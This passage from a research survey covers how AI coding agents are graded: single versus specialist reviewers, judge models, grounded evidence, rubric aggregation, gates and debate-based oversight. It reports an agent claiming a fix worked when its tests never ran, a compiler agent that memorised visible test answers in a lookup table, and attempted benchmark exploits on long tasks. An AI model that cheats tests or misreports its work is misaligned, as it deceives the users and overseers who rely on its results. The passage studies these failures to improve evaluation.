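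Measurements so far give little support for using specialist reviewers. In *When Single Agent Is Enough*, Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026) compared Hydra Reviewer with a single prompt that combined the instructions of all 18 of its agents. They also built a team of agents, each with one specialist tool such as a bug predictor, and compared it with a single agent that had all the tools. The agents in the team passed work among themselves without a coordinator. Every system used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, to review 328 changes to Java code, and models then judged the reviews.

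| | Hydra Reviewer | Single prompt | Team with tools | Single agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate reviews | 48.6% | 55.8% | 74.9% | 63.6% |
| Partly accurate reviews | 21.0% | 15.4% | 11.0% | 25.7% |
| Reviews that ask for a useful change | 89.3% | 94.7% | 79.6% | 97.8% |
| Tokens per review | 47,222 | 1,610 | 35,031 | 3,667 |

The single prompt did better than Hydra Reviewer on most measures and used about 1/29 of the tokens. The team with tools produced more reviews that were fully accurate than the single agent did, but fewer that asked for a useful change, and it cost almost ten times as much. Li and colleagues also had a model revise the code in response to each review. Revisions based on Hydra Reviewer's comments contained significantly more problems on 15 of the 18 aspects of quality.

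However, none of the scores for the reviews themselves measures how many of a change's faults they found, and finding more faults is the main reason to use specialists. The test of revised code comes closer, but it relies on a model to count the remaining problems, and the model's counts correlated with human counts at only 0.395 to 0.684. The results might also differ with a stronger model or with larger changes, where a single agent has more to keep track of.

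*SWR-Bench* does measure the faults found, and its results also favour a single reviewer. It tested CodeAgent, a system in which one agent looks for formatting problems, another looks for functional ones, and the two debate the results. CodeAgent's average F1 was 9.2%, compared with 12.5% for a simple prompt to one model, and its recall was 18.1%, compared with 20.4%. Li and colleagues left CodeAgent out of their comparison because it produced so many irrelevant comments.

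A coordinator can help even when the reviewers are identical. When *SWR-Bench* ran Gemini 2.5 Flash five times on each change and had the same model merge the reports, F1 rose from 15.3% to 20.5%, and further runs added little. The merged reports scored slightly better than one run of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 19.4%, and cost about 0.37 cents per pull request instead of 0.59.

Ten runs raised recall only from 14% to 30%, which shows how far the reviewers' blind spots overlap. If every problem had a 14% chance of turning up in each run, independently of the others, then ten runs would together find

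1 − (1 − 0.14)¹⁰ ≈ 78%.

The coordinator probably discarded some correct findings, but the size of the gap suggests that many problems are very unlikely to turn up however often the same model reviews the code. Specialists could do better than repeated general reviews if their different instructions led them to problems a general reviewer almost never finds. None of these studies ran the fairer test of comparing 18 specialists with 18 runs of one generalist at the same cost.

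Repetition also left precision at about 17%, so roughly five out of six reported problems still matched nothing on the benchmark's list. Someone would have to check such reports against the code before they could count towards a grade.

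## What evidence does each small judgement need?

Even a small question can be impossible to answer from the material a judge has, for example when it is about a rule in a file the judge never sees.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence. Testimony is the agent's own account, such as its closing summary or the output of tests it ran. Structured evidence is material that a program or model has selected and organised without checking it, such as a list of possible omissions. Grounded evidence comes from an independent check, such as a test that the grader ran.

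For the veterinary application's cancellation rule, testimony might be the agent's statement that it enforced the 24-hour limit. Structured evidence might be a note that the code never mentions 24 hours, which could be a false alarm if the code counts 1,440 minutes instead. Grounded evidence would be the result of trying to cancel an appointment 23 hours ahead in the running application. Many grading schemes, including PaperBench's code-only variant, don't use grounded evidence.

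### One fix, four verdicts

Guo and colleagues give an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django has a setting called isnull that lets programmers search for records in which a field is empty. Its value should be either True or False, and an issue called for Django to reject anything else. A coding agent running GPT-5.4 added a line that raises an error if the value is "not in (True, False)", along with a test.

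The fix looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True. It therefore counts 1 as a member of the pair (True, False), and the new line lets it through. The team asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to judge the fix five times with each of four kinds of material:

| What the judge saw | Majority verdict |
|---|---|
| The issue and the diff | Accept, 5 votes to 0 |
| The full record of the agent's work | Uncertain |
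| Organised but unchecked notes | Reject, 5 votes to 0 |
| The result of the official tests | Reject, 5 votes to 0 |

The notes seem to have worked as well as the tests. They included a warning that the agent's way of checking the value "can be surprising for 0/1". But they also included complaints that the agent had edited test files and that some of its commands had failed, which is true of many good fixes. With notes like these, the same model rejected about 75% of the acceptable fixes in the study.

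The agent's own test used the value 1, so it should have failed and exposed the mistake. But the agent's attempts to run it never executed any tests, and the agent still reported that it had implemented the fix. A grader could have produced grounded evidence just by running that test in a working copy of Django.

### Organised notes make judges stricter

The Django fix was one of 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix real issues from ten Python projects. The official tests, used as hidden tests, marked 101 attempts as defective. Of these, 76 were omissions, 16 contained no code changes and nine broke something that had worked. The team developed its methods on 32 of the attempts and kept the other 122 for testing. Judges could accept a fix, reject it or answer "uncertain".

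Judges who saw only the diff missed most omissions. Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine in the development set, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of omissions. They almost never rejected correct work, but only because they accepted almost everything. Even with the full record of the agent's work, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a mid-sized model, caught only 17% of omissions.

Organised notes raised the catch rate but also raised over-rejection. In the development set, GPT-4.1 caught 10 of the 11 defective attempts (91%) and rejected 18 of the 21 acceptable ones (86%). The table shows how six judges performed on the 122 test attempts, first with the notes and then with the official test results.

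| Judge | Catch rate, notes | Over-rejection, notes | Catch rate, official tests | Over-rejection, official tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

A judge that rejected fixes at random would have the same catch rate and over-rejection rate. With the notes, the catch rate was never more than ten points above the over-rejection rate, and for two judges the catch rate was the lower of the two. The notes mostly affected how often a judge rejected fixes and did little to help it tell good fixes from bad ones.

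Giving the judges official test results improved both rates for five of the six. However, the same tests defined which attempts counted as defective, so the judges had effectively been given the answer. Guo and colleagues present this as an upper limit on what a judge could do with a perfect check. The perfect scores show that a model can read a test result and act on it, but not that it can review code.

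Even then, the judge Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of acceptable fixes. In 173 of the 198 wrong rejections the team examined, its conclusion contradicted the evidence it cited. It would quote a line showing that the tests had passed and then conclude that they had failed. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes made the same mistake, apparently because the issue described the old, broken behaviour in detail. Guo and colleagues recommend that when a check gives a clear answer, a program should apply the result directly instead of asking a small model to interpret it.

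Larger models weren't consistently better judges. Qwen3-235B caught the smallest share of defects with the notes, although it has nearly 30 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as Llama-3.1-8B. The six models come from different families and years, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size.

In another experiment, the team deleted one branch of the logic from each of 15 correct fixes, leaving code that still ran. When the judges were told what was missing, Llama-3.1-8B's catch rate rose from 7% to 100%, and GPT-4.1's from 53% to 100%. This is encouraging for rubric trees, which also direct a judge's attention to particular behaviour. But these judges were told that something was missing, while a judge grading a leaf criterion is only asked whether the behaviour is there.

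### Making checks without official tests

Nobody has official tests for a new application, so Guo and colleagues built a version of their method that doesn't need them. It goes through four steps and stops as soon as one gives a verdict:

1. If the agent changed no code, reject.
2. If a program that scans code without running it finds an error that the fix introduced, reject.
3. Have a model write a test from the issue and the fix. Keep the test only if it fails on the old code because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the new code, and accept the fix if it passes or reject it if it fails.
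4. If there is still no verdict, have Llama-3.1-8B vote five times, with "uncertain" as a possible answer.

The condition in step 3 is there because a test that already passes on the old code can't show that the fix achieved anything.

The results were poor. On the 121 GPT-5.4 test attempts that the team could score, the method gave a verdict on 89%. It caught 76% of defective attempts and rejected 66% of acceptable ones. A third of its verdicts were wrong, while rejecting every attempt would have been wrong only 26% of the time, because most of the attempts were defective. On 59 attempts by another agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method caught 80% of defective attempts and rejected 67% of acceptable ones.

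The method was just as weak when it accepted a fix. The published rates imply that it accepted 19 of the GPT-5.4 attempts, and only four of those were acceptable. A vet who relied on its approval would usually get a defective fix.

Of the 21 wrong rejections, 19 came from the last step, where Llama-3.1-8B judged the 85 of 121 attempts that the first three steps had not settled. It had little or no grounded evidence for these judgements.

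The generated tests were only somewhat useful. A fix that failed one was defective 82% of the time. A fix that passed was acceptable only 30% of the time, about the same as the share of acceptable fixes among all attempts that changed any code, so a pass gave the grader almost no information. These percentages are rough because they rest on at most 22 verdicts.

Some generated tests checked too little. One covered only part of the required behaviour, so it passed a fix that the official tests rejected. Others demanded too much, and one failed even the human solution. The team suspected that faulty test environments caused some of the failures, but rerunning 18 failed tests in accurate copies of the projects' environments didn't settle any more cases.

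The judge could also run code itself. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 tools to search the project and run commands, and tried it on 40 of the GPT-5.4 attempts. It reached a verdict on only 55% of them, and 36% of its verdicts were wrong, compared with 46% for the four-step method on the same attempts. It ran less than one command per attempt on average, so this trial is weak evidence about judges that test code thoroughly.

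Findeis, Weers and colleagues found a clearer benefit from running code in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). For each of 310 hard programming problems, they paired a correct solution with a failing one written by GPT-4, and asked judges to choose the better of the two. Without running the code, the judges picked the correct solution only 26% to 42% of the time, worse than guessing, possibly because they preferred the style of code written by similar models. When the judges could run the code, one improved from 31% to 71% and another from 38% to 72%.

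On simple coding tasks, however, running code reduced accuracy by up to 9%. The best judges were already right more than 97% of the time on these tasks, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that errors in the process of running the code cancelled out any benefit. A grader might therefore want to run code only for criteria that are hard to judge by reading.

### Judges that approve code that can't run

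Some checks need no tests. Python can't run a program that breaks its grammar rules, for example by closing a bracket that was never opened, and a built-in function detects such errors quickly. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) found that a judge model often misses them.

Fetanat was repeating an earlier evaluation of three versions of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 421 short programming problems. The versions were the original model, one trained further with rewards for passing tests, and one trained further with rewards for a judge model's approval. In the first evaluation, about 0.4% of each version's answers were invalid Python. In the second, the original model's rate was unchanged, but the trained versions' rates rose to 63% and 67%. Most of the invalid answers had an extra closing bracket, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`.

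The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, saw each problem, a correct reference solution and the answer to be graded. For the model version trained on a judge's approval, it approved 83.4% of the valid answers and 60.6% of the invalid ones. More than half of the answers it approved from that version were code that could not run.

The headline score hid most of this. It was the estimated chance that the judge would approve at least one of 32 answers to a problem, and it fell only from 96.7% to 94.0%. With 128 answers per problem, the damaged version was almost level with the original:

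| Check applied to 128 answers per problem | Original model | Version trained on a judge's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves at least one | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| Judge approves at least one that follows Python's rules | 97.2% | 66.5% |
| At least one passes the tests | 44.2% | 28.3% |

The aggregation rule partly explains this. If a judge approved each broken answer 60% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one approval in five tries would be 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. A rule that needs only one approval hides errors that would be obvious in an average. On single answers, the judge did rate the damaged version 16 points lower than the original.

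Fetanat also inserted one extra bracket into nearly all of the original model's answers. The judge approved 60.2% of the altered answers, down from 84.1% before the change, so it detected some of the damage. But its score for 32 answers per problem was still 91.9%, when the true figure was zero.

The cause of the damage is unknown. Fetanat lacked records of the original model files and settings, and the trained versions may have been loaded incorrectly. The absolute test scores are also too low, because many problems didn't give the model the function name that the tests required. The judge is an older model that was told to answer with a single character and no reasoning, so a current model might notice more brackets. But a grader has no reason to depend on that when a program can easily check the brackets. Fetanat recommends reporting the share of valid answers alongside any judge's score.

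### When a critic helps a weak judge

Many criteria have no ready-made check. For these, a grader can ask a second model, a critic, to look for specific problems for the judge to investigate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when this works in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

In the experiments, a strong model answered a question and a copy of it acted as critic, arguing that the answer was right or wrong. A weaker model then judged the answer. The code questions were 976 competitive programming problems with hidden tests. None of the models could run the code. The table shows the judges' scores under four arrangements. Each is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct answers and one for recognising wrong ones.

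| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-35B, simpler instructions | Qwen3.5-122B as judge | gpt-oss-20B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.792 |
| The answer and its author's defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.777 |
| The answer and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.769 |
| A full debate with replies | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.787 |

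In the first three columns, Qwen3.5-122B wrote the answers and the critiques. The first critique helped, but the replies that followed added no measurable benefit. A full debate used about twice as many tokens as a single critique, so a grader would do better to stop after one.

With a critique, the judge scored about 0.85 in all three of those columns, however well it did alone. Elasky and colleagues found that judges who benefited ended up within three points of the critic's accuracy. A critic therefore helps weak judges most and adds little for a judge that is already as good as the critic.

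Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. With only the author's defence, Qwen3.5-35B wrongly approved an answer in 16.0% of cases. This fell to 8.7% with a full debate. It wrongly rejected an answer in about 3.5% of cases either way. Two other pairs of models made similar gains on a set of visual logic puzzles.

gpt-oss-20B gained nothing from its critic, gpt-oss-120B, and neither did the weakest judge in the study, Qwen3-4B. In both cases, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also behaved differently once a critic was involved. Claude Opus read samples of the verdicts and noted whether the judge had done its own checking. Among gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts, the share with independent checking fell from 82% with the author's defence to 31% with a full debate, and 16% with a single critique. For Qwen3.5-35B, it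 was at least 94% in every arrangement.

No person verified these labels. The critics who were ignored also had little useful to contribute, so the experiment can't show how much harm the lack of checking did.

In one problem, a program had to build a tree of *n* connected points whose subtree sizes added up to a given number. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program refused only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem, found that they worked and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out for itself and tried a tree of three points with a requested total of 3. It saw that the smallest possible total was 5 and rejected the program.

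In the other example, the critic warned the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that a program gave the wrong answer when the input was zero. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and approved the program with 99% confidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in their shorter account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe this as treating a critique as testimony to reconcile with the rest, when the judge should have checked it against the code. Running the program once with zero as the input would have shown whether the critic was right.

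Critics also object to correct answers. On the programming problems, they did so in 3.0% to 10.7% of all cases, usually because they had traced the code wrongly. In one case, a critic left out a step that updated a variable and concluded that the program would print the wrong answer. It repeated the faulty trace after the author pointed out the mistake, and a judge who simply trusted the critic would have failed a correct program.

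Telling the judge to be more sceptical doesn't reliably help. The original instructions told judges to distrust the author's defence and to trace an example themselves. When the team removed these and similar instructions, Qwen3.5-35B's score on answers alone rose from 0.661 to 0.746, but gpt-oss-20B's fell from 0.792 to 0.723 (see table). Part of that fall may have come from replies in the wrong format. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more often.

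Critics can also help find flaws in the tests. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that debate made judges much more likely to approve answers that failed the tests. They traced this to flaws in the tasks and tests, and used records of the debates to help models audit every task. The models flagged problems in 646 tasks, most often a specification with more than one reasonable reading. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day, which gives ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but its test accepted only nine. Two models independently wrote programs that returned ten dates, and the judge approved both, but both failed the test.

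## If every part passes, does the whole work?

Even when there is good evidence for every small judgement, a decomposed grade assumes that an application that meets each requirement will work as a whole. But features such as booking and cancelling can each work alone but fail when used together, and how much such a fault lowers the grade depends on the aggregation rule.

### Features that work only separately

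*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a 1,500-line program that reads data files to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. In each task, the agent gets a written specification and visible tests, which it can run as often as it likes. The visible tests check features one at a time, and hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, separate visible tests check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a single hidden test might do all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and each task has a reference program that passes both sets of tests.

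The main measure is the gap, the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of hidden tests it passes. In about 2,000 runs, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the experimenters organised its successive attempts.

| Size of reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Visible tests per task | Hidden tests per task | Largest gap |
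|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 102 | 21 points |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 80 | Not reported |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 99 | 100 points |

Zhao and colleagues also found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small tasks have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

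The team's explanation is that connections between features multiply much faster than the features themselves. But thinner testing is another possible reason. In the table, the largest tasks have about nine times as much code as the smallest but almost the same number of visible tests, so the number of visible tests per 1,000 lines falls from about ten to about one. The experiment can't separate the effects of size and thinner testing. In practice, larger applications often get thinner testing, because a grader is unlikely to write ten times as many criteria for an application that is ten times as long.

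### Cheating or inability?

Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means raising a score without doing what the user wanted. They argue that a genuine solution would pass both sets of tests, because the hidden tests add no new requirements. A gap therefore shows that the program doesn't meet its specification, but the agent may have failed because the task was difficult, without trying to fool anyone.

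Some runs did involve cheating. One agent had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run, a real compiler of 7,900 lines, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program managing the run chose the table because it kept the version with the best score on the visible tests.

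Such cases were rare. A more common problem was that a database's features each had their own code and didn't share information. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of failure isn't deliberate.

If the agents could combine features but had no incentive to, showing them tests of combinations should close the gap. When the team tried this, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. Weaker models also had larger gaps than stronger ones. Both results suggest that inability to combine features explains much of the gap.

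SpecBench also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had used a different collection of tests, so it could not have been tailored to SpecBench. It still did worse on the hidden tests, passing 83.3% of them compared with 97.8% of the visible ones. It passed over 97% of the tests that combined features, but it often accepted invalid programs, such as one that gives three values to a function that takes two, which its developers' tests had never checked for. Here the gap came from a missing requirement and not from features that failed to combine, and a grader can't tell which of these has happened from the size of the gap alone.

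Attempts to cheat may still be common on long tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), another benchmark of long software projects, audited 20 tasks and found attempted exploits in 15 of them, although no run earned credit from one. The attempts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so cheating would often take less compute if it worked.

The client can get an application that passes every test but is still broken, either because the agent memorised answers or because the features don't work together. Hiding the criteria from the agent prevents memorisation. Checking whether the features work together requires tests that use several of them at once.

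### How errors add up

Judges also make mistakes, and the aggregation rule determines what those mistakes do to the grade. Suppose that an application has 100 leaf criteria with equal weights, and that the judge gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time. If *e* is the error rate, *n* the number of leaves and *ρ* the correlation between any two verdicts, the standard error of the grade (its typical random variation) is

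SE = √( e(1 − e)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ).

If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and the standard error is 3 points. If *ρ* is 0.2, the standard error is about 13.7 points. As with overlapping criteria, adding more leaves then barely helps, because the standard error can't fall below 13.4 points.

This kind of correlation can easily arise, for example when a judge sees the wrong files for a whole branch of the tree or believes a misleading comment that affects twenty criteria. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, uses a formula of the same form for repeated attempts at a task. With three attempts at each of 60 tasks, a 50% pass rate has a margin of error of 7.3 points if the attempts are independent, and 12.7 points if the three attempts at a task always have the same result.

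Adding leaves also can't remove a systematic error. If 75% of the requirements work, a judge who is wrong 10% of the time in each direction will pass 90% of the working ones and 10% of the broken ones, for an average grade of 70%. The same judge will give a flawless application an average of 90%.

A mean also hides serious faults. With 100 equally weighted leaves, one fatal defect lowers the score by a single point, well within the random variation. Requiring every leaf to pass instead makes the result very sensitive to small judging errors. If the judge wrongly fails 3% of correct leaves, independently of one another, a flawless application has a 5% chance of passing (0.97¹⁰⁰). To give it a 90% chance, the judge could wrongly fail only about one correct leaf in 1,000.

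A compromise is to treat only some of the criteria as gates. The table compares the three rules for a judge who wrongly fails 3% of correct leaves and catches 80% of broken ones.

| Rule for 100 leaves | Flawless application | Same application with one fatal defect |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | Average grade of 97.0% | Average grade of 96.2% |
| Every leaf must pass | Accepted 4.8% of the time | Accepted 1.0% of the time |
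| Ten gates, one of which covers the defect | Accepted 74% of the time | Accepted 15% of the time |

Of the three rules, only the one with ten gates separates the two applications reasonably well, but it works only if someone thought to make the right criterion a gate.

Correlated errors have the opposite effect on a rule that requires every part to pass. If the judge's mistakes tend to occur together, more gradings contain no mistakes, so a flawless application passes more often.

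Repeating each judgement can also help. If the judge votes three times on every leaf and the majority decides, the error rate falls from 3% to about 0.26%, assuming the votes are independent. A flawless application would then pass all 100 leaves 77% of the time, but grading would take three times as many judgements. Votes from the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the real improvement would be smaller.

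### Caps, zeros and gates

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark from Toptal, a company that connects clients with freelance engineers, add two kinds of override to a weighted mean. The benchmark has 100 tasks, each a change to a large codebase that the task's author knows well. The median reference solution changes 471 lines, and the median task has ten weighted criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", and if one fails, the grade can't exceed a cap that the author sets, such as 0.60. Gates carry no weight, and failing one makes the grade zero. In simplified notation:

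- if any gate fails, the grade is 0
- if a blocker fails, the grade is the smaller of the weighted mean and the cap
- otherwise, the grade is the weighted mean.

Suppose the veterinary application has a weighted mean of 0.90 but shows clients' addresses to any visitor. Its grade is 0.60 if privacy is a blocker with a cap of 0.60, and zero if privacy is a gate. The blocker has no effect on an application that already scores 0.45, because that is below the cap.

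Vrdoljak and colleagues kept partial credit because a strict pass/fail rule would hide differences between the weaker models. Four of the seven models they tested earned full marks on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, but their average grades ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, and one was clearly ahead of the other three.

Failed blockers capped the scores of 274 of the 3,495 runs, and failed gates reduced the scores of 80 to zero. These rules lowered Claude Opus 5.5's overall score by 3.7 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 2.9, but did not change the ranking. Their effect on individual tasks can be much larger. On a task about cancelling jobs in a queue, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6%.

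A mistaken gate would do just as much damage, so the team checks each grading program before using it. The reference solution must earn full marks, while the untouched codebase and a change that only adds comments must both fail every weighted criterion and score zero. A condition such as "the existing tests still pass" can be a gate but not a weighted criterion, because the untouched codebase would meet it. For 35 tasks, the grading program also had to accept alternative correct solutions, and for 30 it had to reject deliberate cheats. Programs check almost all of the criteria, and judge models determine only 0.85% of the total weight, which avoids most of the random judging errors that make gates risky.

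In *sudo L7*, gates are more common and a model judges every criterion. The 60 tasks have 1,287 criteria between them, each of which checks one thing, and engineers with long experience wrote them. Apart from 90 criteria for extra credit, each has one of four severities:

| Severity | Meaning | Criteria | Can fail the attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crux | The point of the task | 69 | Yes |
| Critical | Missing it sinks the work | 305 | Yes |
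| Major | Missing it may sink the work | 632 | No |
| Minor | Worth getting right but rarely decisive | 191 | No |

An attempt passes only if it fully meets every crux and critical criterion. The grader, GPT-6 Sol, can run the code and reads the record of the agent's work. It doesn't see each criterion's severity, which a program applies afterwards, so the team can try a different pass rule on the stored verdicts without grading everything again. Hiding the severities may also stop the grader from being more lenient when failing one criterion would make the whole attempt fail, although Heiner and colleagues don't test this.

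Of the 374 gating criteria, 203 concern something other than whether the code works. In one task, the user of a charitable giving app asked for a way to split a donation between several organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, and all 267 of its tests passed, as did four browser tests. But the app could already split donations, and Opus had seen the code that did it. A grader that checked only the new feature would have found nothing wrong, even though the app now had two systems for the same job.

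The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts, and 13 of the 19 models passed less than 19%. These rates look low partly because an attempt must meet every gating criterion to pass. The average task has about six, so an agent that met each one 90% of the time, independently, would pass about 52% of its attempts. Grading errors add up in a similar way. If the grader wrongly failed 3% of the gating criteria that an agent had met, a perfect agent would pass about 83% of its attempts.

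Heiner and colleagues compared three models, as candidate graders, with human engineers on five tasks from a wider pool. A second engineer agreed with the first on 85% of 293 verdicts, and each model agreed with the first engineer on 85% or 86%. The models therefore agreed with the first engineer about as often as the second engineer did, but 85% is not very high when an attempt must pass every gate. If disagreements were independent and equally likely on every criterion, two engineers would agree on all six gates only 38% of the time. They would still often agree on the final result, because failing any one gate fails the attempt.

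The 85% figure may be too high because, whenever all the models agreed, the engineers saw their verdict before confirming or overturning it. The study also gives no results for GPT-6 Sol, the benchmark's grader, which Heiner and colleagues chose after an internal comparison.

The same study suggests that similar accuracy on the parts doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on the whole. The engineers and models also chose the better of two attempts at the same task, for 15 pairs of attempts. The second engineer and Gemini 4 Argon each agreed with the first engineer on 14 pairs, and Claude Fable 5.1 agreed on 13. GPT-6 Astra agreed on only nine, although it had matched the first engineer on 86% of the individual criteria. With so few pairs, its true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 32% to 84%.

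### Checking how the verdicts fit together

A gate still treats each criterion separately, but some requirements connect several facts, such as "if a client has cancelled, no reminder goes out". *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to find the facts and a logic program to check how they combine.

Their example is an agent that books a trip to Paris. The user has $800 to spend and wants the hotel to start on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The system works in four steps:

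1. A model splits the request into small factual questions, such as the total cost and the arrival date.
2. A program reads the answers from the booking records where it can, and a model answers the rest.
3. The system writes the rules in Dafny, a programming language designed for proving that code is correct. Here the rules are that the cost must not exceed the budget, and that if there is a flight, the hotel must not start before it arrives.
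4. Z3, a program that solves logical problems, checks whether all the rules hold.

Each booking looks reasonable when a judge sees it alone, and the total of $750 is within budget. But the hotel booking starts a day too early, so the verdict is "unsafe".

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on records of agents doing tasks such as booking travel and ordering food, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge model. The table shows its average accuracy on the work of seven agents.

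| Set of tasks | One verdict from the model | Model writes and runs its own Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Following the user's constraints | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Fabricated results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

The gains are substantial, but the "correct" verdicts came from a majority vote of three models, including Claude Opus 4.5. The judge and the reference may therefore share some mistakes. The team didn't test the method on codebases, where the facts are much harder to extract than a booking date.

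The proof covers only the last step. If the model misreads a date or leaves out a rule, Z3 will correctly combine the wrong information. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors came from splitting the request or extracting the facts. The final rule also requires every constraint to hold, so errors in the facts can accumulate just as wrong verdicts on 100 leaves do.

Someone also has to think of the rules that connect the parts. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about agents that split up their own work. Rewarding an agent for solving its subtasks doesn't show whether they were the right ones, so the paper's training method rewards a decision to split a task only if the whole task succeeds. A grader could similarly test a rubric tree by checking whether applications with high scores work from start to finish.

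### Checking only part of a tree

Checking a whole rubric tree takes a lot of work. If each claim splits into *q* smaller claims, a tree with *d* levels of splitting has *q*ᵈ leaves. With ten claims per split and four levels, that is 10,000 leaves.

Debate avoids the need to check every part. An author breaks the main claim of their work into smaller ones, and a critic picks one to challenge. The author breaks that one down in turn, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. The debate follows only one path through the tree of claims, and the person judges only the claim at its end.

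*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. A critic claims that a function in a large pull request returns the wrong value for a certain input. The pull request's author traces the code to show that the value is right. The critic challenges one step, saying that a library (a package of ready-made code) doesn't behave as the author assumes. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system uses a different version. A person can settle that by checking the version number, without reading the rest of the pull request.

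This depends on the critic knowing where to look. A critic who doesn't know can pick claims at random, and whether that works depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose the author of the veterinary application claims that it meets 32 of the 40 criteria, and the vet will accept it if it meets at least 24. If the application should fail, at least nine of the 32 claims must be false. Checking eight of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. But if the application must meet all 32 criteria and only one claim is false, eight random checks will find it only 25% of the time.

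Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a general theory in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Their number *ρ* (not the correlation above) measures how easily false claims can change the result without being noticed. When the rule is a majority vote and two-thirds of the claims are supposedly true, at least a quarter of those claims must be false for the result to be wrong. Checking one of those claims at random then has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one, and *ρ* is 4. When all of *n* claims must be true, one false claim is enough to make the result wrong, and *ρ* is *n*.

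The critic has at least a 1 in *ρ*ᵈ chance of exposing a false conclusion in one debate. A tree with two levels and 99 claims per split has 9,801 leaves. Under the majority rule, the chance is at least 1 in 16, so 47 debates, each ending in one human judgement, are enough to catch a false conclusion 95% of the time. If every claim must be true, the chance could be as low as 1 in 9,801, and reaching 95% would take about 29,000 debates, which is more work than checking every leaf.

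The critic in their protocol can also object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the author then loses. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than *ρ*ᵈ if it learns about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. For software, this suggests that random checks can work for a graded requirement such as "at least 60% of the features work", but that a grader should check every gate.

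### Flaws that nobody can locate

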